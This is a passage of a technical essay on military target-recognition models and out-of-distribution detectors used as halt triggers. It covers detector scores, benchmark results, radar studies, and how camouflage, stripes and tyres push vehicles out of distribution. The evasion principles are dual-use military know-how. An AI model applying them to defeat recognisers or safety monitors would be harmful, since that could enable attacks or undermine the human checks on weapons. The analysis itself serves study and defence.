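# Decoys, camouflage and countermeasures as distribution shift engineered by an enemy

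## Target recognition, distribution shift and halt triggers

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find and label military objects in images from a camera, thermal imager or radar. Many current systems rely on machine learning. Engineers train a model, called a recogniser, on a large number of labelled images, adjusting it until its labels match the ones supplied. In *Zebra Trucks*, an RFE/RL news report on the war in Ukraine, Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, explained that the algorithm learns on its own which colours, patterns and textures go with each label.

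Recognisers tend to do worse when the images they receive in use stop resembling the images they learned from, a difference called distribution shift. Snow or a new camera can cause it, and an enemy can cause it on purpose. In mid-2026 Russian military trucks appeared in zebra stripes. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, argued in his Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that a model may fail to recognise such a truck because striped trucks are unlikely to occur in its training data.

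One safeguard against distribution shift combines an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector with a halt trigger. The detector scores each input by how much it differs from the training data. If the score gets too high, the halt trigger stops the engagement until a human authorises it again.

### From image to engagement

A recogniser turns an image into a short list of boxes. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for several common designs. The model first produces about a thousand candidates, each a rectangular box with a score for every class on the model's list. Software then discards candidates whose confidence falls below a threshold, which Montoya and colleagues set at the value that gives the best accuracy on ordinary test images. In many designs, non-maximum suppression then removes boxes that overlap others and probably cover the same object.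 The final output might be three boxes, one of them labelled "truck, 0.91".

A recogniser can only assign the classes it has learned, so one that learned only tanks, trucks and howitzers will either ignore a fire engine or label it as one of those three. A label given with high confidence can still be wrong. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows a recogniser without a giraffe class labelling a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96.

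The OOD detector works on the boxes that survive. Lee and colleagues turn its score into a rank, roughly the share of ordinary reference boxes of similar size that look at least as strange as the new one. The giraffe had a rank of 0.002, meaning that only about two ordinary boxes in a thousand looked as strange, while a real horse had a rank of 0.92. The detector flags a box when its rank falls below a level α that the designer picks. Lee and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate, the share of ordinary boxes that are flagged, stays at or below α if the ordinary boxes in use come from the same source as the reference boxes. They don't guarantee how often the detector flags strange inputs, because that depends on the input as well as on α.

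The threshold for flagging an input matters because false alarms add up when many objects are in view. Montoya and colleagues use a common setting that passes 95% of ordinary inputs and falsely flags the other 5%. If a road has twenty ordinary vehicles and their scores are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A designer therefore has to decide whether a flag on any bounding box in view stops the engagement, or only a flag on the box the weapon is heading for.

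System design and policy determine what happens after a flag. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists human intervention and a safe fallback among the possible responses, and points out that engineers have to plan alerts and how decisions are routed from the start. For weapons, the closest official text to a halt trigger is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time frame, a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A system that cannot do so must terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing.

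The clause does not mention strange inputs. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, noted that the geographic limit was new in that version and that the wording allows for other kinds of constraint. A limit based on an OOD score could be one, but that is an interpretation of the directive that a designer would have to defend. A weapon can be in the permitted area at the permitted hour and still face an object that its recogniser cannot handle. Hodge and colleagues give a similar example from driving, in which a rare traffic sign falls within the conditions a car's makers planned for but appears in so few training images that the model never learned it.

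In practice, a halt trigger would act late in an attack. According to RFE/RL, the Hornet, a US-made attack drone in Ukrainian service, reportedly offers a "choose-and-forget" attack, in which the operator selects an object, perhaps one that AI has pointed out, and the drone dives on it. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes, but in an attack like the Hornet's, that authorisation comes before the dive. A halt trigger would return the decision to the operator if the object began to look strange during the dive, which would require a working link and a few spare seconds.

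### Four kinds of shift

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define shift as any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of an object's image, x, and its true class, y. They also complained that researchers used several names for one idea and one name for several ideas, which is still true. For example, Hodge and colleagues use "label shift" for the arrival of a new class, while others use it for a change in how common the classes are.

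Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(x), while the relation between input and class, P(y|x), stays the same. A military example is a change in the angle from which radar images of vehicles are taken. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, a study from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained fifty copies of a classifier on simulated radar images of ten types of vehicle. Average accuracy was 79% on real radar images from an elevation angle close to the one in training. It was 54% on 114 images of two of the same vehicle types from about 30 degrees, where the vehicles cast shorter shadows.

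*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines semantic shift as the appearance of classes that were absent from training. An army that fields a new type of missile launcher causes semantic shift for every recogniser whose class list predates it.

Prior shift is a change in how common each class is, P(y), while each class looks the same as before. Suppose a recogniser labels 90% of military trucks and 5% of civilian trucks as military. About 95% of its "military truck" labels are right on a test set with equal numbers of both, but only about 15% are right on a road where one truck in a hundred is military. This case is plausible, since the Ukrainian strikes in RFE/RL's report include attacks on trucks on roads that military and civilian traffic share.

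In concept shift, the same input takes on a different meaning, so P(y|x) changes while, in the pure case, P(x) does not. Suppose a recogniser learned to label a certain model of armoured vehicle "enemy", and friendly troops then capture a few dozen and drive them. The images are the same, but the label is now wrong for some of them. *A unifying view* ranks concept shift as the hardest of the shifts researchers had tried to tackle. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that it is hard because no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

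The four types of shift affect an OOD detector differently because its only input is the image x. Covariate and semantic shift can both raise its score. Under prior shift, each truck still looks ordinary. Under pure concept shift, the distribution of images does not change, so the detector flags images at the same rate as before. A better detector would not help, because the missing information is not in the image. The same would be true of a decoy that matched the real vehicle in every pixel.

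War can also cause several of these shifts at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues did not cover cases where the inputs and their relation to the classes change together, partly because they thought such cases were rare and partly because they thought them impossible to solve.

### Shift that an enemy chooses

The four kinds describe what changes but not why. To discuss the cause, let P be the distribution of the training data, Q the distribution in use, f the recogniser and s the OOD score.

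In natural shift, Q does not depend on f or s; fog, for example, forms regardless of which recogniser is in use. Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, say that classifiers are traditionally designed on the assumption of this independence, and that the assumption fails once somebody can learn the classifier and alter the data to make it err.

In adversary-driven shift an opponent picks Q from a feasible set F, the set of all distributions it is able to bring about. It chooses

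Q = arg max { V(Q; f, s) − c(Q) : Q in F }

where V is the opponent's average payoff when inputs come from Q and the other side uses f and s, and c is the cost of producing Q. In Yasodharan and Loiseau's game, V is the probability that the defender takes the attacker's data for ordinary data. On a battlefield V could be the chance that a truck survives, or the number of missiles that hit plywood. It could even be the number of engagements that stop for no good reason, and then the opponent wants flags.

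Physics, money and knowledge limit what the opponent can do. Mathematical work often represents these limits as a small region around the training data. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021), for instance, the adversary observes the model and then may choose any distribution within a distance ε of the original. This is convenient for proofs but fits vehicles badly. Repainting a truck is cheap and changes its pixels a great deal, while hiding its engine heat may be expensive even though it changes the image only slightly.

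The opponent's knowledge is the hardest limit to determine. An opponent seldom knows f and s. It may have a drone that crashed intact, or only a record of which trucks burned and which got through. It then maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs about f and s, and corrects those beliefs as results come in. It also benefits from moving second. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) models the contest as a game in which the defender publishes a classifier and the adversary then picks a modification that may depend on it. Armies do not publish their recognisers, but the enemy has much the same chance to respond when a model's parameters stay fixed until the next retraining.

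This dependence on f and s separates the two sorts of shift, though it may not be visible in the image. For example, smoke from a burning field is natural shift, but identical-looking smoke is adversary-driven if it comes from a generator that a crew switched on because a drone was overhead.

### Four outcomes of an encounter

When a recogniser and its OOD detector process an image that contains some object of interest, one of four things happens.

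| Outcome | What the system does | Can a halt trigger act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly recognised | Draws a box with the right label; the OOD score stays under the threshold | No, and it has no need to |
| Missed | Draws no box | No, because the detector has nothing to score |
| Misidentified without a flag | Draws a box with a wrong label; the OOD score stays under the threshold | No |
| Flagged | Draws a box, with a right or a wrong label; the OOD score passes the threshold | Yes |

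A halt trigger can act only on the last of these. It cannot respond to misses, which may be common. Montoya and colleagues found that in one part of a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, 59% of the images of unknown objects produced no box, so the published detector scores for that part were based on the other 41%. They also found that unknown objects close to a known class more often got a box but were more easily confused with that class, while very different objects mostly went unnoticed and so could not be flagged. If the missed object is an enemy tank, there is no engagement to stop, even if the detector scores the whole frame instead of the boxes. It is worse if the recogniser misses a person beside a truck that it labels correctly, because the strike goes ahead with every score normal.

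A halt trigger is supposed to prevent unflagged misidentification, and Rainey and colleagues measured how often it happens. They looked closely at four of their fifty classifiers, with the detector set to a false alarm rate of about 1%. On real radar images from the familiar angle, between 8% and 24% of the unflagged images had the wrong label, depending on the classifier. On clean simulated images, which lacked the heavy noise of the training set, the detector flagged between 48% and 92%, but the classifiers had labelled more than nine in ten of those flagged images correctly. A halt trigger wired to that detector would therefore have stopped many engagements in which the label was right. All of the shift in this experiment was natural, not engineered to fool the classifiers.

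A halt also helps only to the extent that a human can identify the target better than the machine can. That is probably easy with striped trucks, and Humphreys told RFE/RL that a person can readily see through the paint. It is harder with an object built to deceive people as well.

The US directive calls for sufficient confidence that weapons will work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Much of the evidence on OOD detectors, including Rainey and colleagues', concerns natural shift, and a detector's average performance on natural shift can overstate how well it will work when an enemy chooses the conditions. For example, engineers might test a detector under twenty conditions of weather, season and terrain, and find that it flags 98% of the recogniser's errors in nineteen of them and 40% in the twentieth, for an average of about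 95%. If all twenty conditions are equally likely, 95% is a fair forecast. But an enemy who can easily produce the twentieth condition will produce it every day, and the forecast is then 40%, or lower if the enemy finds a worse condition that nobody tested.

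## How out-of-distribution detectors work and how benchmarks test them

Most OOD detectors use numbers that the recogniser already computes to label an image, so engineers can add one to a trained recogniser without retraining it. A neural network turns an image into a list of features, h, which may be several hundred numbers long. Its last layer turns the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. Some detectors use the logits and others use the features.

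### Four scores

In each formula below, a higher score means a stranger input.

Maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is the oldest of the four and the simplest. The softmax function converts the logits z_c into probabilities that add up to one, and the score is whatever probability the top class leaves over:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and s = 1 − max_c p_c

One detection score treats an input as strange if the recogniser is unsure which label to give it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reject the reasoning behind this score but describe it as highly competitive on benchmarks.

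The energy score also uses the logits. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, give it as

s = −T log Σ_c exp(z_c / T)

where T is a constant called the temperature, often 1. Adding 5 to every logit leaves MSP unchanged, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. It lowers the energy score by 5. Energy therefore keeps a piece of information that MSP discards, namely how large the logits are overall.

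The Mahalanobis score uses the features. Engineers compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix S that records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, with each direction scaled by its usual spread:

s = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

A deviation of two units matters little in a direction where ordinary trucks differ by ten, but a lot in one where they hardly differ.

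The fourth score is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, or kNN. The detector divides each feature vector by its length, so that only its direction remains, and measures the distance from the new vector to the k-th closest one in a stored set of ordinary examples:

s = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖, where u = h / ‖h‖

This method makes no assumption about the shape of each class, but the detector has to store the examples and search them. Gursoy and Mansard put the number of stored vectors at 1.28 million for a recogniser trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Storing and searching that many could be a burden on a small drone, whereas the energy score needs only the logits.

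### From features to a flag

Suppose a recogniser is trained only on trucks and tanks and reduces each image to two features. For simplicity, let the first feature be the truck logit and the second the tank logit. Training trucks cluster around (6, 2) and tanks around (2, 6). Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so the Mahalanobis score is the ordinary squared distance to the nearer centre.

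To set a threshold, the engineers compute scores for ordinary images that they did not use in training. For a false alarm rate of 5%, they choose the value that 95% of the scores fall below. In this example, the threshold is about 0.16 for MSP, −4.5 for energy, 6 for Mahalanobis, and 0.02 for kNN with k = 1 and two hundred stored examples.

A combine harvester has features (9, 5). Its truck probability is exp(9) / (exp(9) + exp(5)), or 0.98, so the recogniser labels it "truck" and its MSP score is 0.02. Its Mahalanobis score is (9 − 6)² + (5 − 2)² = 18. A real truck, half hidden by trees, has features (3.5, 1.2). The recogniser also labels it "truck", with a probability of 0.91.

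| Score | Threshold | Harvester, labelled "truck" | Half-hidden truck, labelled "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Energy (T = 1) | −4.5 | −9.0 | −3.6, flag |
| Mahalanobis | 6 | 18, flag | 6.9, flag |
| kNN (k = 1) | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Only the Mahalanobis score flags the harvester. The harvester's energy score is lower than a typical truck's, which is about −6, so it counts as more ordinary. This happens because large logits lower the score whatever object produced them. kNN misses the harvester because it ignores vector length, and the harvester's vector points in nearly the same direction as that of a stored truck at (5.5, 3). Two of the scores flag the half-hidden truck, though its label is correct. Other scores would do better with other numbers. For example, MSP would flag an object at (4, 4), halfway between the classes, and energy would not.

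Setting the threshold this way fixes only the false alarm rate, and the detection rate can be poor. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, with thresholds that passed 95% of ordinary images. On average, scores based on logits let through more than 60% of the OOD images.

### AUROC and false alarms at 95% detection

Researchers usually report AUROC, which lets them compare detectors without choosing one threshold. It is the fraction of pairs, each made of one ordinary and one OOD image, in which the OOD image has the higher score. Suppose four ordinary images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three OOD images score 4, 5 and 7. The OOD image scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83.

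The other common figure is the false alarm rate at 95% detection, usually written FPR@95. The evaluator lowers the threshold until the detector flags at least 95% of the OOD images, then measures the share of ordinary images it also flags. In the example, the threshold has to drop to 4 to catch all three OOD images. The ordinary image that scored 6 is then a false alarm, and the rate is one in four. Li and colleagues use the same name for the share of OOD images missed when 95% of ordinary ones pass, so FPR@95 figures are comparable only between papers that define it the same way.

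Neither figure measures how a detector would perform in the field. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would stop half of all engagements. FPR@95 depends on a threshold that the evaluator can find only with the OOD images, as Gursoy and Mansard point out, and an army doesn't have the OOD images it will encounter later. For deployment, they recommend setting the threshold from ordinary images, as in the truck example.

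### What the benchmarks contain

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, dogs and trucks. Hendrycks and Dietterich made CIFAR-10-C in 2019 by corrupting its test images with software effects such as noise, blur, fog, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, collects shifts that occurred without such editing. Its data include tissue slides from hospitals that supplied no training data, wildlife photographs from new camera sites, and satellite images from later years. Both benchmarks were built mainly to measure how much accuracy a model loses when the data shift, and their classes mostly stay the same.

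OpenOOD tests OOD detectors mostly on images from new classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides these images into near and far sets. For a recogniser trained on CIFAR-10, the near sets are photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 further categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The far sets are iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), Textures and OpenImage-O. With a thousand classes it is hard to say what counts as near, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet sets by detector performance and called the ones where detectors did worse "near".

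Benchmarks differ on whether a detector should flag a foggy picture of a known object. OpenOOD's "full-spectrum" test counts a flag on a blurry picture of a dog as a false alarm, because the picture still shows a dog. Zhang and colleagues found this test a significant challenge for every detector they tried. A halt trigger faces the same problem, because it should not stop a recogniser that can still identify a truck in fog.

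Gursoy and Mansard ran OpenOOD's ImageNet test on four network designs in 2026. Each cell below gives the AUROC, averaged over the near and far groups, followed by the false alarm rate at 95% detection.

| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.81, 59% | 0.87, 47% | 0.80, 67% | 0.82, 60% |
| Energy | 0.83, 53% | 0.92, 38% | 0.71, 89% | 0.77, 79% |
| kNN | 0.81, 53% | 0.90, 35% | 0.82, 51% | 0.80, 53% |

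Even with an AUROC of 0.92, the detector flagged 38% of the ordinary images when set to catch 95% of the OOD ones. The strongest detector on RegNet, a logit score called GEN, flagged 32%. Energy did best of the three on two of the networks and worst on the other two, so a detector's result on one recogniser is a poor guide to its result on another.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) found the same when they kept the network design fixed and varied only the training. They tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 and eight OOD sets. The pairing of detector and model accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, and the kind of OOD image for 34%. Training methods that raised accuracy above the standard level tended to make detection slightly worse.

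Gursoy and Mansard's table doesn't include Mahalanobis. In Zhang and colleagues' 2023 results for ImageNet, it reached only 0.55 on the near sets and 0.74 on the far ones. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, trained models on scanned documents with one class left out, and Mahalanobis did better there, scoring between 0.86 and 0.94 at spotting the missing class.

Balachandran's work also shows that a benchmark can be wrong. A detector he was auditing had scored 0.326 at spotting memos, far below what guessing would score. The memos were supposed to be unknown to the model, but they were a class it had been trained on, and the detector had used them as examples of ordinary documents. When he deleted the class and retrained, the same detector scored 0.911.

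Nobody who produced any of these shifts stood to gain from a detector's failure. NINCO uses deliberately difficult images, but it does so to measure detectors fairly, and the images stay the same when detectors change. OpenOOD even supplies separate OOD images for tuning a detector's settings before the test. The scores therefore measure performance on natural shift only. Gursoy and Mansard also test deliberately altered images, but as a separate benchmark.

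### Flags and errors in radar images

AUROC measures how well a detector separates ordinary inputs from OOD ones. Catching wrong labels is a different task, and Rainey and colleagues compare the two directly in their radar study.

The fifty classifiers in that study learned from 806 simulated images, and the training software added heavy random noise to each image every time the image was used. The noise made the classifiers less sensitive to backgrounds and single pixels, and it raised their accuracy on a validation set of real radar images from 11–26% to 73–92%. The fifty differed only in their random starting weights. Of the four that Rainey and colleagues studied closely, A was the least accurate on the validation set and D the most, with B and C in between.

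The detector used the kNN score on 256 features, with noisy simulated images as its stored examples. The table shows the range across the four classifiers for k = 1. Setting k to 10 or 100 gave broadly similar results.

| Images | Number | Flagged | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 10,000 | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 1,345 | 48–92% | 91–99% |
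| Real, familiar elevation angle | 1,345 | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, elevation about 30 degrees | 114 | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 7,200 | 100% | No right label exists |
| Random noise | 7,200 | 100% | No right label exists |

The detector flagged the clean simulated images far more often than the real ones from the familiar angle, yet the classifiers labelled the clean ones more accurately. The detector had picked up a real difference between the clean images and the noisy ones used in training. But the classifiers had learned to handle noise, so its absence didn't make them less accurate. Classifier B was even more accurate on the flagged clean images (92%) than on the unflagged ones (83%).

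Flags were more informative on real images from the familiar angle, where 52% to 78% of flagged images were correctly classified, compared with 76% to 92% of unflagged ones. The published counts imply that a halt trigger would have stopped 56% of classifier D's errors, a little under half of A's and B's, and 23% of C's. More than half of all its stops would have been for correctly classified images.

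At 30 degrees the detector caught nearly all of the errors, but only because it flagged nearly every image. Its flag rate was a poor guide to a classifier's accuracy. The detector flagged more of the images with classifier D (96%) than with classifier A (88%), although D labelled 81% of the images correctly and A only 26%.

Rainey and colleagues also checked whether accuracy across all fifty classifiers correlated with the share of images the detector did not flag. The correlation was statistically significant only for real images from the familiar angle, and it was weak, at 0.30 to 0.36 depending on k. They concluded that their detector was not a good proxy for whether a classifier still worked. The study is limited because it used one small network design and relied on some of the real images to choose the noise level. A second measure of strangeness gave similar results, though they have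 not published the details.

The gap also appears with ordinary photographs. Krumpl and colleagues tested how well detectors separate misclassified photographs from correctly classified ones. kNN had an AUROC of 0.88 at detecting OOD images but only 0.63 at detecting these errors. GRAM, which uses features from several layers of the network, was among the most consistent at detecting OOD images but scored 0.50 on errors, no better than chance. MSP did best of the three on errors, with 0.85, which makes sense because it measures uncertainty about the label. The same property hurt its OOD detection, since it often confused misclassified ordinary images with OOD ones.

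### The wrong-question argument

Li and colleagues think the problem lies in the features a recogniser learns, not only in the choice of score. Training teaches it whatever features separate its own classes, but doesn't push it to learn what separates those classes from everything else. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it labelled with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require the features that tell cats from dogs, so the dogs overlapped with the cats in feature space. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from ordinary images with an AUROC of 0.537.

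Li and colleagues argue that no feature or logit score measures whether an input comes from a different distribution, which is what users want to know. Feature scores measure how far an input's features are from those in training, and logit scores measure how unsure the model is about which known label applies. The model can be unsure about an ordinary photograph because it shows several objects, and it can confidently give an unknown object a known label. When Li and colleagues compared ordinary ImageNet photographs that had several valid labels with OOD images, logit scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6.

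To find out how much of the failure a better score could fix, they trained a simple linear classifier on features from both ordinary and OOD images, an advantage no real detector has. They counted whatever the classifier got wrong as irreducible error for any detector that uses those features. On a difficult OOD set, even a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data had more than 5% irreducible error. Irrelevant features caused a second part of the failure. Restricting Mahalanobis to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one OOD set made it worse on others, and nobody can pick them without knowing which OOD images the detector will face.

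They also tested the usual remedies. Training a model to be unsure about a large set of sample outliers improved detection on most benchmarks, but it cut accuracy on corrupted images of known classes by over 10%. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the training outliers resembled the test outliers.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, make the best case for detectors, though not as a reply to Li and colleagues. They argue that detectors fail for reasons that can be measured and often fixed. Mahalanobis did badly on ImageNet, for instance, but later work fixed much of this by rescaling the features, so the problem was the raw features rather than the idea behind the score. They then built a tool that predicts which detectors will suit a given model from eight measurements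 of how tightly its training features cluster, without using any OOD images. They fitted the tool on one network design and tested it on another. Its shortlists closed 55 to 80% of the gap between always using the single strongest detector and making the best available choice.

This helps an engineer who has to pick a detector, and it counts against the view that the approach is hopeless. Some error is still irreducible, because even the best available detector can't separate a dog from a cat if their features are the same. Balachandran showed that one dramatic failure was a benchmark mistake, but he found that the gap remained after he corrected it. Across 19 clean tests, a classifier given labelled OOD examples scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without them closed the gap.

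*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* replaces the single score with a set of statistics from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The method can then tell kinds of shift apart as well as detect them. That would help a halt trigger treat fog differently from an unknown vehicle, but the method still measures how the input differs from the training data, not whether the label is wrong.

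Military recognisers may learn from only one kind of sensor, which could weaken out-of-distribution detection. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that, under an idealised form of training, a model trained on a single domain, such as satellite images or X-rays, discards the features that mark the domain because they don't help it to tell the classes apart. The model should then fail to notice an image from outside that domain. Rainey and colleagues trained their classifiers only on radar images, yet their detector flagged every photograph and every image of pure noise, so the loss is evidently not always complete in practice.

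A monitor meant to catch errors can be tested on errors directly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) proposed judging a monitor by how many wrong predictions it discards, and called this out-of-model-scope detection. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the idea to cameras that guide aircraft landings. It defines a model's scope as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate, whether or not they resemble the training data. By that standard, a clean radar image of a tank is within scope and should pass. Guérin and colleagues found that very good OOD detection results can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those results doesn't identify the one that catches the most errors.

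When an out-of-distribution detector is used as a halt trigger, a test has to report how many wrong engagements it would stop and how many right ones it would interrupt. A commander can't work out either number from an AUROC of 0.9 on new classes of photograph. Measuring them requires labelled images from the conditions in which the weapon will be used.

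## Camouflage, paint and thermal masking

Camouflage changes the image of a real target but not what the target is, so a truck under a net should still be labeled a truck. This makes camouflage a covariate shift, like the one caused by a new radar angle, except that the enemy chooses it.

Branches and nets cover a vehicle's wheels, windows and gun barrel, and add edges of their own. Paint changes the colour and texture but keeps the outline, and thermal covers change which parts look warm. Suppose a recogniser gives an uncamouflaged truck a confidence of 0.91 and discards every candidate box below 0.40. A few branches on the bonnet might lower the score to 0.60, and the recogniser would still box the truck and label it correctly. A net over the cab and wheels might leave a shape that fits "howitzer" better, and the recogniser would label it as one. Under thick foliage, the best candidate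 box might score 0.25, so the recogniser would discard it and miss the truck.

The OOD detector may flag the truck with branches or the supposed howitzer, but it cannot flag the truck under foliage because it has no box to score. Concealment can therefore prevent a warning even when the OOD detector scores every box it receives correctly.

This also distorts engineers' statistics. Suppose 100 covered trucks drive past, the recogniser boxes 30, and the detector flags 24 of those. An engineer who counts only the boxed trucks will report a detection rate of 80%, though 70 trucks never got a score. If the crews then improve their covers and only 10 of 100 trucks get boxes, the same detector raises eight flags, and the log looks as if fewer trucks had passed. Lowering the recogniser's confidence threshold would give the detector more to score, but many of the extra boxes would contain bushes and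 shadows.

### The cardboard-box trial

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, developed a system under its Squad X programme to spot people approaching a squad. Scharre describes its test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story. A squad of Marines walked around in front of the system for six days to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch the robot before it detected them, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him.

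The model had learned to recognize people walking and little else, so it missed these. A human guard would probably have noticed a moving box, and Phil Root of DARPA recalled that the pair could be heard giggling the whole time. This is an anecdote about eight people on one day, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the trial doesn't indicate what AI could do by 2023.

### Tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks

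Around August 2023, Russian crews began laying old tyres on the wings of bombers and strike aircraft. A satellite image from 28 August shows a Tu-95MS bomber at Engels-2 Air Base with tyres on its wings and fuselage. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* says that TWZ, which published it, was the first to suggest that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare sensor images with a stored picture. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called tyres on wings a classic unclassified example of something many computer vision models have difficulty with. She gave no figures. Her remark makes the effect on models credible, but it doesn't show that any weapon missed an aircraft because of tyres.

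The trucks followed in late May 2026, when pro-Russian bloggers began posting pictures of military vehicles in high-contrast paint. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), which carries a France 24 report, shows a KAMAZ truck in a photograph shared on Telegram on 31 May. TWZ also found the paint on Ural trucks and described two patterns, one of broad, mostly straight stripes and the other of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres.

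The method resembles the "dazzle" paint that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. Dazzle broke up a ship's form rather than hiding the ship, so that a submarine crew looking through a periscope would misjudge its speed and course and aim badly.

One Russian blogger said the stripes were meant to confuse the Hornet, a polystyrene attack drone that reportedly costs $6,000. Ukraine has used it since the spring of 2026 against Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Humphreys told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", and De Cubber agreed that patterns missing from the drone's database would affect its performance.

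An out-of-distribution truck can lead to any of the four outcomes, depending on the system. A recogniser that relies mostly on outline may still label the truck correctly, while one that relies on plain green panels may draw no box or mislabel the truck. The system can flag the truck only if it still draws a box and its score responds to stripes. Even a flag may suit the enemy if it stops the attack.

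Whether the paint works depends as much on the human operator as on the model. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* reported in July 2026 that every drone still needed at least one operator. An operator who watches the video will notice a striped truck sooner than a green one. TWZ therefore concluded that the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera, and that it is probably meant for the search phase, before a drone commits to a target. RFE/RL noted that the Hornet's design could let one person oversee several drones. If that person waits for the software to point out targets, nobody will look at a truck the software misses.

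Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on Army TV on 3 June that the paint "will not prevent us in any way" from burning the vehicles, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He may well be right, particularly if his pilots choose trucks by eye. But he had an obvious reason to say so in public, and the report gives no strike figures for painted and plain trucks. A Russian blogger who reported on the paint also thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms, though he added that only combat would show whether it did.

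Nobody has published a measurement of the effect. Researchers could compare hit rates for striped and plain trucks on the same roads, or run a recogniser on pictures of both, but the result would depend on the sensor. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, told France 24 that the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said it also matters whether the paint reduces the heat signature.

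Ukraine can respond by retraining its models on striped trucks, but this takes time and thousands of images, and the Russians can then change the pattern. TWZ pointed out that a drone could also be trained to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warned that a model trained too heavily on one pattern may mistake a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building for that pattern.

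### Vehicles under branches and nets

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, measured how ordinary military camouflage affects a recogniser. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, they tested it on camouflaged vehicles, then tried to recover the lost performance with synthetic training images.

They report results as mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the evaluator lists the recogniser's boxes from most to least confident and marks each one right or wrong. A box is right if it has the correct label and overlaps the true box enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Going down the list, the evaluator tracks precision, the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the area under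 the curve of precision against recall.

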